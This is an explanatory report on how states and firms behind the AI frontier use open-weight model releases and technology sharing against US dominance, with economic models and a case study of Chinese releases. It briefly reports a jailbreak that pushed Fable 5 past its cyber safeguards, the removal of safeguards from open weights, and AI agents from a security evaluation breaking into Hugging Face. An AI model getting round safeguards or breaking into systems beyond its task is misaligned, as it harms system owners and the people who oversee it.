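# How states behind the AI frontier use technology sharing against a frontier monopoly

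## What is the frontier monopoly, and what can followers share against it?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest of them, and in June 2026 the United States government showed that it can stop foreigners from using them. States and firms elsewhere depend on these models or compete with them from behind. Many have responded by publishing models for anyone to download, promising poorer countries training and computing equipment, and arguing publicly that no one country should control AI. Sharing technology may be a way to weaken the leaders' position, win customers, aid development or insure against losing access, and one release can serve several of these purposes.

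### Weights, services and compute

An AI model learns during training by adjusting numbers called weights. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough computers can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone may download, modify and train further on new data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers through a connection called an application programming interface (API).

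Open-weight means less than open-source, a term that traditionally also covers the code and training data, so that others can rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A developer that publishes weights therefore gives away a finished model but usually keeps part of the method for making the next one.

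A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to refuse a customer, monitor requests or switch the model off, all of which the developer of a closed model keeps. Published weights sit on machines that the developer cannot reach, and Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall them. Users can remove the built-in safeguards with a little further training. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used models from the American company Meta, whose licence forbade this. The irreversibility attracts foreign users because no government can switch off a copy that runs on their own hardware.

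Users of open-weight models still need hardware, and the largest models require a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. A ministry or university without a data centre will have to rent machines from an owner who can end the lease, so it still depends on whoever owns the chips, even though open weights free it from depending on the developer.

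### Whose monopoly?

There is no frontier monopoly in the ordinary economic sense, because several American firms sell competing models and also face competition from cheaper ones. In a ranking of 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduces, closed models held the top four places and open-weight models the next four. The best open-weight model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much.

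Compute is more concentrated. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. That figure comes from a June 2025 count and combines two unequal shares. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, published newer figures in its collection *Geopolitics of AI*. Using customs records, it estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

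Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. But these companies rent much of their capacity to others or use it for tasks such as ranking posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total between them, so they form an oligopoly at most.

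The word "monopoly" fits a state better than a company. A company has market power when it can raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers to a rival, so competition limits that power. But competition doesn't limit a government's power to forbid sales. If the US government bars sales to a foreign customer, that customer can't switch from Anthropic to OpenAI, because both companies must obey US law. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general pattern in 2019, using financial messaging and the internet as examples. They used the term "chokepoint effect" for the ability of states at the hub of a global network to cut others off from it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services behind them.

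The complaint about a frontier monopoly is therefore mainly about jurisdiction, and it applies to more than one country. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that China also has export controls and could restrict its own firms' future models.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

For years American export controls on AI applied to chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

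On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all access by foreign nationals. The order came as an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a given kind of transaction, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful residents.

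Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

The government and Anthropic never agreed on the reason for the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and had used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an attack. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said that the jailbreak opened up something close to a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the fault or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), lists weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, an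 earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its tests are right, the order kept foreigners from a capability that Moonshot already offered them. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press notes that this report rested on one source.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Users who prompt a model never see its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review notes that regulators had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

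On 26 June the government let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

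The loss was modest. Fable 5 had been public for three days when it became unavailable, it returned in less than three weeks, and customers could use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model in the meantime. But the way it happened alarmed followers. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without notice and usually without any contractual remedy, Woodward and Rogoyski write, and at first the order made no exception for allies. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be cut off overnight. Customers cannot plan for a legal order as they would for a technical failure, because the supplier cannot fix it.

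The request to OpenAI makes it harder to read the episode as just a feud between the Trump administration and Anthropic, though the two had already clashed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March. Even if a feud did explain the episode, that would hardly reassure a foreign government, which would then depend on relations between an American president and an American company.

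Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. The possibility of denial was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

### What followers can give away

**Open-weight release.** The day after the withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and advertised borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on one from China's Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, regard both as replies to Washington. That is plausible for the advertising and the timing, but much less so for the models themselves, because a competitive model takes longer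 than a day or two to train.

By the time a developer decides to publish a model, it has already paid for training, and another copy costs almost nothing. But the developer loses exclusivity. Under a licence like Z.ai's, any cloud company may host the model and keep the revenue, competitors may study and adapt it, and the developer cannot withdraw it if someone misuses it. Some US developers accept this loss too. Of 25 government-backed model projects that disclose which published model they build on, CNAS counts 14 that use Meta's Llama.

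**Capacity building** is help with training, equipment, data or models that lets another country use and govern AI on its own. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative is a small example. It has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared servers and aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 across at least five institutions by its third. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to channel such help on a larger scale.

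Unlike publishing a model, sharing computing power costs more with each additional recipient, because each needs machines, electricity and staff. The machines also have to be replaced as they age. Pledging this help costs much less than delivering it, so pledges and deliveries need to be counted separately. Such help also need not target a rival. The Cape Town project's stated purpose is to provide locally governed computing for African researchers, and CNAS's description of it mentions no rival.

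**Anti-monopoly rhetoric** presents control of AI by one country or a few companies as wrong or dangerous, through speeches, declarations and slogans. Macron's warning is a mild example. The Japanese laboratory Sakana used the same worry as a sales pitch, promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

Public statements take a state little effort to make, but others can later hold it to them. A government that denounces foreign control invites questions about its own "sovereign AI", meaning AI that it can run under its own law and that no foreign party can switch off. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union were backing sovereign AI projects, according to CNAS (2026). More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The American firm Nvidia alone supplies the chips for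 45% of the infrastructure projects. A state that has called access to AI a common right will also find it awkward to restrict its own models.

Of these instruments, only a published model gives users a substitute good enough for the same task on the day they lose access to the original model.

### Who is behind, and by how much

A leader is a state or firm that produces the strongest models, and a follower is one that does not. Britain, France, Japan, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are followers. China is harder to classify. Woodward and Rogoyski group it with the United States as a "producer state" and treat everyone else as dependent. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, as The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported in April.

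China is still second, and the gap is clearer when measured in time than in percentages. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured, on 3 December 2026, how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, roughly the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

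How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the task. In cyber capabilities, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in the summer.

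Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, these figures also give a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. The measure is rough because developers on either side may have stronger models that they have not released, and most outsiders cannot test a model like Mythos 5, which is open only to a few partners.

The gap in hardware is far wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China can therefore offer a model about three months behind the frontier, but much less computing power to go with it. A three-month lag hardly matters to a ministry that wants to summarise documents, but it matters more to a bank that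 must find a flaw in its software before an attacker does, and Chinese models are further behind at that task.

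## Why would a state or firm that is behind give its technology away?

A developer whose model trails the frontier gives up less by publishing it than a leader would, because customers who can buy a better model will not pay much for a weaker one. Publishing may also cut rivals' profits, increase demand for something else the developer sells, or bring in users it could not have reached alone. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats open releases as competitive choices and observes that people often see them as altruism, partly because the usual ways of valuing a product fail when its price is zero. Each of these motives works only under certain conditions, and most of the motives apply to companies as much as to states.

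### Lowering the leader's price

In this example with invented numbers, a customer values the leader's answer at 10, and the leader spends 1 to produce it. If the customer has no alternative, the leader can charge up to 10, for a margin of up to 9. A follower then publishes a free model whose answer is worth 8 to the same customer and costs the customer 1 to run. Using the free model leaves the customer a surplus of 7, so the customer will buy from the leader only if doing so leaves a surplus of at least 7. The leader can therefore charge at most 3, which reduces its maximum margin to 2.

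| Free model | Customer's surplus from it | Leader's highest price | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Worth 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Worth 8, but setting it up costs 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Cannot do the task | 0 | 10 | 9 |

When both models cost the same to run, the leader's margin equals the difference in value between them. If the leader's model is worth 10 to a customer and the free model improves from 8 to 9, the margin halves from 2 to 1. But the leader can still charge full price for tasks the free model cannot do, so it loses little if most of its revenue comes from those tasks.

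*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds the same effect in a formal model of a provider that negotiates with the firms using its AI. Open weights give those firms a better fallback if the negotiation fails, so the provider collects lower fees.

A closed competitor selling an equally good model at cost would push the leader's price down just as far. But publication makes the low price permanent, because the follower cannot raise it later, and it lets any company with the hardware serve the model. The follower also loses very little by publishing in this example, because if it had kept its model closed, the leader could have charged slightly less than 3 and kept every customer, even with the follower selling at cost.

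The row with set-up costs matters for large customers. Most customers buy a service rather than a set of weights, as Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a study from Italy's central bank. The service includes the software around the model, search, reliable hardware and a contract with someone who is liable when it fails. A bank that has to assemble all this itself gets much less than 8 from the free model.

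The leader can also respond with a better model. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out when that is profitable, assuming a closed developer earns only on its advantage over the best open model. In the numbers above, raising the leader's model from 10 to 12 adds 2 to its margin whether the free model is worth 8 or doesn't exist. The free model weakens the reason to upgrade only if it will soon pass the leader's current model. If it is about to reach 11, the leader earns 1 by upgrading and nothing otherwise. So a follower that stays behind reduces the leader's profit but not the reward for the next improvement, although lower profit may make that improvement harder to finance.

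Other followers may suffer more than the leader. A free model worth 8 leaves no margin to a company selling another model worth 8. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights. Taboga compared share prices around the announcement. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) fell by 35.1% and its Chinese competitor MiniMax by 17.1%, while futures tied to the unlisted American companies fell by 1.8% for Anthropic and 5.0% for OpenAI. Taboga doesn't treat these figures as causal estimates, since the same days brought company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, and the futures may trade too thinly to be informative. Still, even if the release was aimed at American leaders, investors expected it to hurt other Chinese companies more.

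### Selling what goes with the model

When a product gets cheaper, demand rises for its complements, the products people use with it, so a firm can give one product away to sell more of another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), gives the example of a software firm that gives its program away to sell consulting and technical support. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them in its cloud. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips used to run AI models.

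Giving technology away is profitable only if the giver owns a complement that others can't supply just as cheaply. A developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) expected start-ups to keep their models closed because they have nothing else to sell, while big companies have other services. Share prices fit this explanation. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides their models, lost about 1% in the days when Zhipu lost a third of its value. But Moonshot and Zhipu are young companies that depend mainly on their models for income, and they publish them anyway, so complements can't be the whole explanation.

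A state can benefit from complements that no single company owns. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robot makers, whose use of the models then yields industrial data that competitors lack. Open models can also enrich the leader's country, though. A Chinese release that cuts OpenAI's margin can increase Nvidia's sales, because running a free model takes chips, and Nvidia sells far more of them than Huawei. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, while the use of open models grew quickly. Many things drove that revenue growth, but it supports Taboga's conclusion that open weights move profits between parts of the industry rather than eliminate them.

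### Standards and outside developers

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended his company's open models by saying that "open-source software often becomes an industry standard". He said that Meta can more easily use what other companies invent when they build on its technology. A standard also helps its owner keep customers, because those who have built around one model have to redo some of that work if they leave.

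How much a developer protects itself by sharing its technology depends on whether customers' experience with its model carries over to another model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that chooses its fee and its degree of openness, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Customers who work with the developer's model learn to adapt it more cheaply, which gives them a reason to stay. But the tools and information the developer publishes also make the competitor's model easier to adopt.

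If the customer's experience matters little, the developer does best by opening everything and charging a high fee until the customer leaves. If it matters moderately, the developer restricts openness to stop the customer from switching. If it matters a great deal, the developer lowers the fee and opens up again, since the customer will stay anyway. Keeping the customer is harder if the experience is useful with any model.

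A follower therefore faces a trade-off, because it needs customers who can easily leave the leader but will find it hard to leave the follower. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and it could presumably move again.

Outside developers may also help the follower improve its technology. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models this as a game in which each player tries to maximize its lead over its strongest rival, or minimize how far it is behind. A player that publishes gains from outsiders' contributions, but its rivals gain from seeing its work. It should publish when its own gain exceeds the gain to whichever rival is then strongest.

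Suppose the leader stands at 100 and the follower at 80 (again invented numbers), and either would gain 3 from outsiders by publishing. The follower should publish, because the leader already knows most of the contents and would learn only 1, so the gap would narrow from 20 to 18. The leader should not publish, because the follower would learn 6 from its release and the gap would narrow to 17.

The result depends on the leader learning little from the follower, which Mladenovic and colleagues assume but do not measure. Luong gives reason to doubt this assumption, writing that Chinese laboratories developed advances in model design and training that are now standard across the industry. Leaders can learn such methods from technical reports even when they have no use for the weights. The result also depends on only one player winning the game's prize, so that a follower loses nothing by helping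 those further back. Moonshot and Zhipu compete for the same customers, so each could lose business by helping the other.

Evidence on the size of the outsiders' contribution is indirect. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to estimate what developers gain by being open. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. They attribute the rest to the long-run benefit of learning from what others build and making a better next model. But they infer this benefit by assuming that developers choose how open to be in order to maximise profit. If a developer published to please its government or to hurt a rival, their estimate of the long-run benefit would probably include the effect of that motive.

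Improvements also reach the developer less directly than in ordinary open-source software, where volunteers repair the shared code. Users of an open model produce training data, applications and experience, but the developer has to find these and use them in its next model, and it may never see what happens on other people's machines.

### Computing power and trust

A shortage of chips gives followers a reason to publish their model weights that leaders mostly lack. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it presented Kimi K3, because it didn't have the computing power to serve everyone who wanted it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that publishing the weights lets a company use data centres that others have already paid for. Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions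 and API access, and it was the only company selling access to K3 for the eleven days before it published the weights on 27 July.

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips working together (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a Chinese developer that relies on outside hosts will often rely on American ones. The hosts keep the record of what customers asked for and whether the answers satisfied them, unless they agree to share it. Without that record, the developer reaches more users but loses the feedback that was supposed to improve its next model.

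Open weights can also win customers who would refuse a closed product from the same supplier. A ministry that fears Chinese surveillance can run a Chinese model on its own machines and send nothing to China. Such control can also matter for practical reasons. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, whose staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried closed models from commercial providers, but these refused requests that contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the staff finished the work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, which also kept the evidence private. This is one incident, and nobody has compared the models systematically on such work, but it shows why a customer might want a model whose supplier cannot restrict how it is used.

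This kind of trust has limits. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that organisations may not know what is in a model whose training they can't examine. Running the model locally prevents the developer from reading prompts, but it does not remove biases or hidden behaviour from its training. Open weights will attract customers who fear being cut off, but those who fear sabotage may still prefer a closed model from a friendly country.

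### Bostrom on openness and the race

In 2017, Bostrom examined how openness in AI would affect the world. He set aside the tactical advantages for particular developers, but his argument is still relevant to states and firms that are behind. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers will differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them will work close to the frontier. A small group is then less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. The leader is also less able to pause for safety work, because a competitor may overtake it in the meantime.

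Openness makes a monopoly less likely, as a follower would want, but a follower that succeeds in making algorithms common property also shifts the competition to hardware, where the United States is far ahead. That suits a country that can build data centres but lacks ideas, which is hardly China's position in 2026. However, Bostrom was mainly considering the publication of science and source code. Releasing weights without the training recipe should narrow the gap between leader and followers less than he expected.

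Bostrom also pointed out that a developer can start out open and become closed when the stakes rise. As long as it keeps that option, its openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. Published weights are a partial exception, because nobody can take back the copies. A country that builds on them can keep using the current model but has no guarantee of getting the next one.

### Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance

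States have helped others acquire far more dangerous technology than today's open models. France gave Israel sensitive nuclear assistance from 1959 to 1965. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig compiled a dataset of such transfers to find out why suppliers agree to them. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, and he found no support for the common view that suppliers do it for money.

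Kroenig (2010), in a talk also titled *Exporting the Bomb*, calls a state powerful relative to another if it could invade that other state. Once the weaker state has nuclear weapons, the powerful state can no longer easily invade or threaten it, and the powerful state's promises to protect other countries lose some of their value. A state that could never have invaded does not lose these advantages, and it benefits if the new weapons constrain a stronger rival. Kroenig concludes that states are more likely to give nuclear help when they are weak relative to the recipient, when they share an enemy with it, and when they do not depend on a superpower for their security.

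The theory explains why a follower in AI might tolerate or even welcome the spread of a capability that alarms the leader. When the capability spreads, the leader loses an advantage that the follower never had. The theory also suggests that countries under American protection, such as the Gulf states and most members of the European Union, will be more careful about sharing than China or Russia.

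But the analogy fails for published weights in an important way, because two of Kroenig's three conditions concern the choice of recipient, and a developer that publishes weights can't choose who gets them. France could help Israel alone, but anyone can download Moonshot's weights, including China's partners and enemies, criminals inside China, and the American companies Moonshot competes with. Because the weights can be copied freely, a developer that later regrets the release can't undo it. Recipients also gain less, since a model some months behind the frontier gives them nothing that the leader lacks, while a nuclear weapon can deter an invasion by a much stronger state.

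Economic motives also matter more in AI than in the cases Kroenig studied. He could set them aside because his data did not support them, but AI companies have several plausible commercial reasons to publish, and often the company rather than the state decides. His theory fits gifts of chips, data centres and training better, because a government can choose who receives them.

### Telling strategy from business

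A company may release its technology for ordinary business reasons, even if the release hurts leading American AI firms. Four questions help to distinguish such a release from one intended to hurt them.

| Question | Ordinary business | Strategy against the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Investors and customers who expect a return | A government that covers what the developer loses by publishing |
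| Who decides? | The company's managers | Officials who order, time or forbid releases |
| What does the giver hold back? | Whatever it can sell, such as hosting or its best model | As little as possible of what would cut the leaders' revenue, even if it could have sold it |
| What happens when it catches up? | It closes its best models and charges for them | It keeps publishing at a cost to its own sales while foreign leaders still have revenue to lose |

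General government support for AI is weak evidence that governments pay developers to publish their models. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and that Beijing subsidises customers' access to models, but closed models can benefit from both policies. Money that a developer receives only if it publishes would be much better evidence. Taboga cautions that a low price does not prove a subsidy, since efficient engineering can also lower prices.

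It is hard to observe why a state or firm decides to share its technology. Luong leaves open whether China's openness reflects a real preference or an adaptation to the shortage of chips. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion when it released Kimi K3, which would have given it its own reasons to seek attention. A government may also approve of what its companies would have done anyway. Cases in which a company and its government want different things are more informative, for instance when officials press a company to publish a model it would rather sell.

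Developers usually seem to hold technology back for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Google publish smaller models and keep their best ones closed, and Moonshot's eleven-day delay let it sell access before anyone else could. It would be much harder to find a commercial reason for a developer to give away its most profitable model if it had no hosting, chips or subscriptions to sell alongside it.

Whether a developer stops sharing its technology once it catches up is only a partial guide to why it shared. Earlier research reviewed by Jamison and Yu suggests that the incentive to publish declines as a model nears the frontier, so a commercial developer should become more closed as its models improve. But a state that had used openness only to weaken a leader would also have less reason to continue once it led. Developers also close for other reasons. Meta made its Llama models widely available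 through 2025 and then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note, although it had not taken the lead. Closing at the frontier is therefore evidence against a principled commitment to sharing, but it is consistent with both commercial and strategic motives. If a developer kept publishing when it could earn more by selling, that would count against a purely commercial explanation and raise the question of who was covering the loss.

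## How does China use open-weight releases?

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government presents them as a public good and an answer to American control of AI. But the government's uses for the models don't explain why companies publish them. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, and Moonshot's first model was closed, but both companies published later models to win customers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, still keeps its main models closed.

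### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion weights and works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek also published a technical report and several smaller models trained on R1's answers, but it did not release the training data or code.

DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models despite US limits on chip exports, and larger Chinese releases followed. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a trillion weights. Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* described the model as an attempt to keep an edge over competitors such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4 later reached 1.6 trillion weights, according to Fortune (2026).

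Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. The company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), placed the model behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that R1 had helped to popularise, in which only some parts of the model work on each piece of text. K3 uses 16 of its 896 such parts at a time, so about 104 billion weights are active, less than 4% of the total. This reduces computation but not memory use, because all the weights must be ready for use. The files take up 1.56 terabytes even though Moonshot compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, and the company recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model.

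Moonshot published a technical report and infrastructure it had used for training along with the weights, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua did not list training data among the published material. K3's licence was also stricter than K2's, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares their wording.

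| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2025 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| Weights | 671 billion | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Licence | MIT | MIT with an added clause | Moonshot's own |
| Condition for very large commercial products | None | Display the name "Kimi K2" | A similar display rule |
| Condition for companies that sell access to the model | None | The same display rule | An agreement with Moonshot, if the company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months |

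The revenue limit applies to the combined revenue of a company and its affiliates, and almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, according to the newsletter Interconnected. A company can still run K3 for its own staff without paying. But few customers can afford the hardware, so most will use K3 through a host, and the new clause therefore covers much of the model's commercial use. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reports that Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of what they earn from K3, with no agreement yet.

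If hosts compete with each other, such a fee would only slightly weaken the pressure on American prices. In the earlier example, a customer values the leader's answer at 10 and the open model's answer at 8, and running costs are 1. A host that gives Moonshot 30% of its revenue must charge at least 1.43 to cover its costs. The customer's surplus then falls from 7 to 6.57, and the leader can charge up to 3.43 instead of 3. On the day Moonshot published the weights, however, most of the seven hosts that Willison counted were charging the same price as Moonshot rather than undercutting it.

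The strongest Chinese release since then is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 23 October. It is K3 with much more training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training before the open release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available. Moonshot has now twice released the weights of its best model within two weeks of starting to sell it.

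### Why the companies publish

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview that R1 showed the company's leadership that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li's second reason for openness, quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), was access to the American market. He said a Chinese company had to be open to get in at all, because "people just don't accept your API". Zhipu had particular trouble with trust because the US government had put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The list is a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

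The order of events fits Li's account, which mentions no officials, though he was describing his own employer, and companies like to present their decisions as clever.

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. According to Interconnected, it attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later models, which American programmers gradually discovered. By March 2026, a month after releasing Kimi K2.5, Moonshot had more demand than it could serve. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported that some business customers offered commitments worth tens of millions of dollars, with prepayment guarantees, to get priority on Moonshot's computers. Other companies can host the models and serve some of this demand, and the Kimi K3 licence lets Moonshot charge them.

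Competition may also have pushed companies to open their models. Once DeepSeek was giving R1 away, a Chinese company with a closed model of similar quality could hardly charge much for it, but it could at least gain attention by releasing the weights. One company's decision could therefore spread through the industry without instruction from Beijing.

Larger companies have more to lose from releasing weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media described a disagreement inside Alibaba in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who prioritized API revenue. Cheung and Wang write that the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. In July the company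 still said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Much of the difference is probably because ByteDance and Alibaba already have many customers and the data centres to serve them, while Zhipu and Moonshot first needed to get noticed.

### The shortage of computing power

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of the computing power of the United States and is two years behind as a result, according to a GitHub document cited by Cheung and Wang. Epoch AI's estimates of where the world's AI compute has gone imply about 14%, which is still a very large gap. The two figures may cover different chips, and Liang was speaking to people whose money could help with the shortage.

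American companies invest more than Chinese ones and use more compute for their largest training runs. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while the main Chinese cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was higher, at $98 billion. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

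A developer can be two years behind in hardware but only about three months behind in published models, because better methods let it match an existing model with less compute than the original needed. The hardware shortage matters more when the developer serves millions of users or trains something nobody has built before. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, warned in January that the overall gap with American models may not have narrowed at all.

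Publishing weights partly offsets the chip controls, because foreign hosts can run the models on chips that China cannot buy. Chinese developers can also study each other's models, so they need to use less of their scarce compute on repeating experiments. Neither benefit gives them more chips for training the next model, though revenue from hosts may help pay for more.

Chinese chipmakers also benefit. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software programmers use to write AI programs for its chips, because much existing code depends on it. When a developer publishes weights, engineers at Huawei and smaller chip companies can adapt their own software to the model without waiting for permission, which gives customers a good model to run on Chinese hardware. Liang said that domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia. Open weights can help improve the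 software for Chinese chips but don't solve the problem of making enough of them, and Liang said that production remained a constraint. He also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

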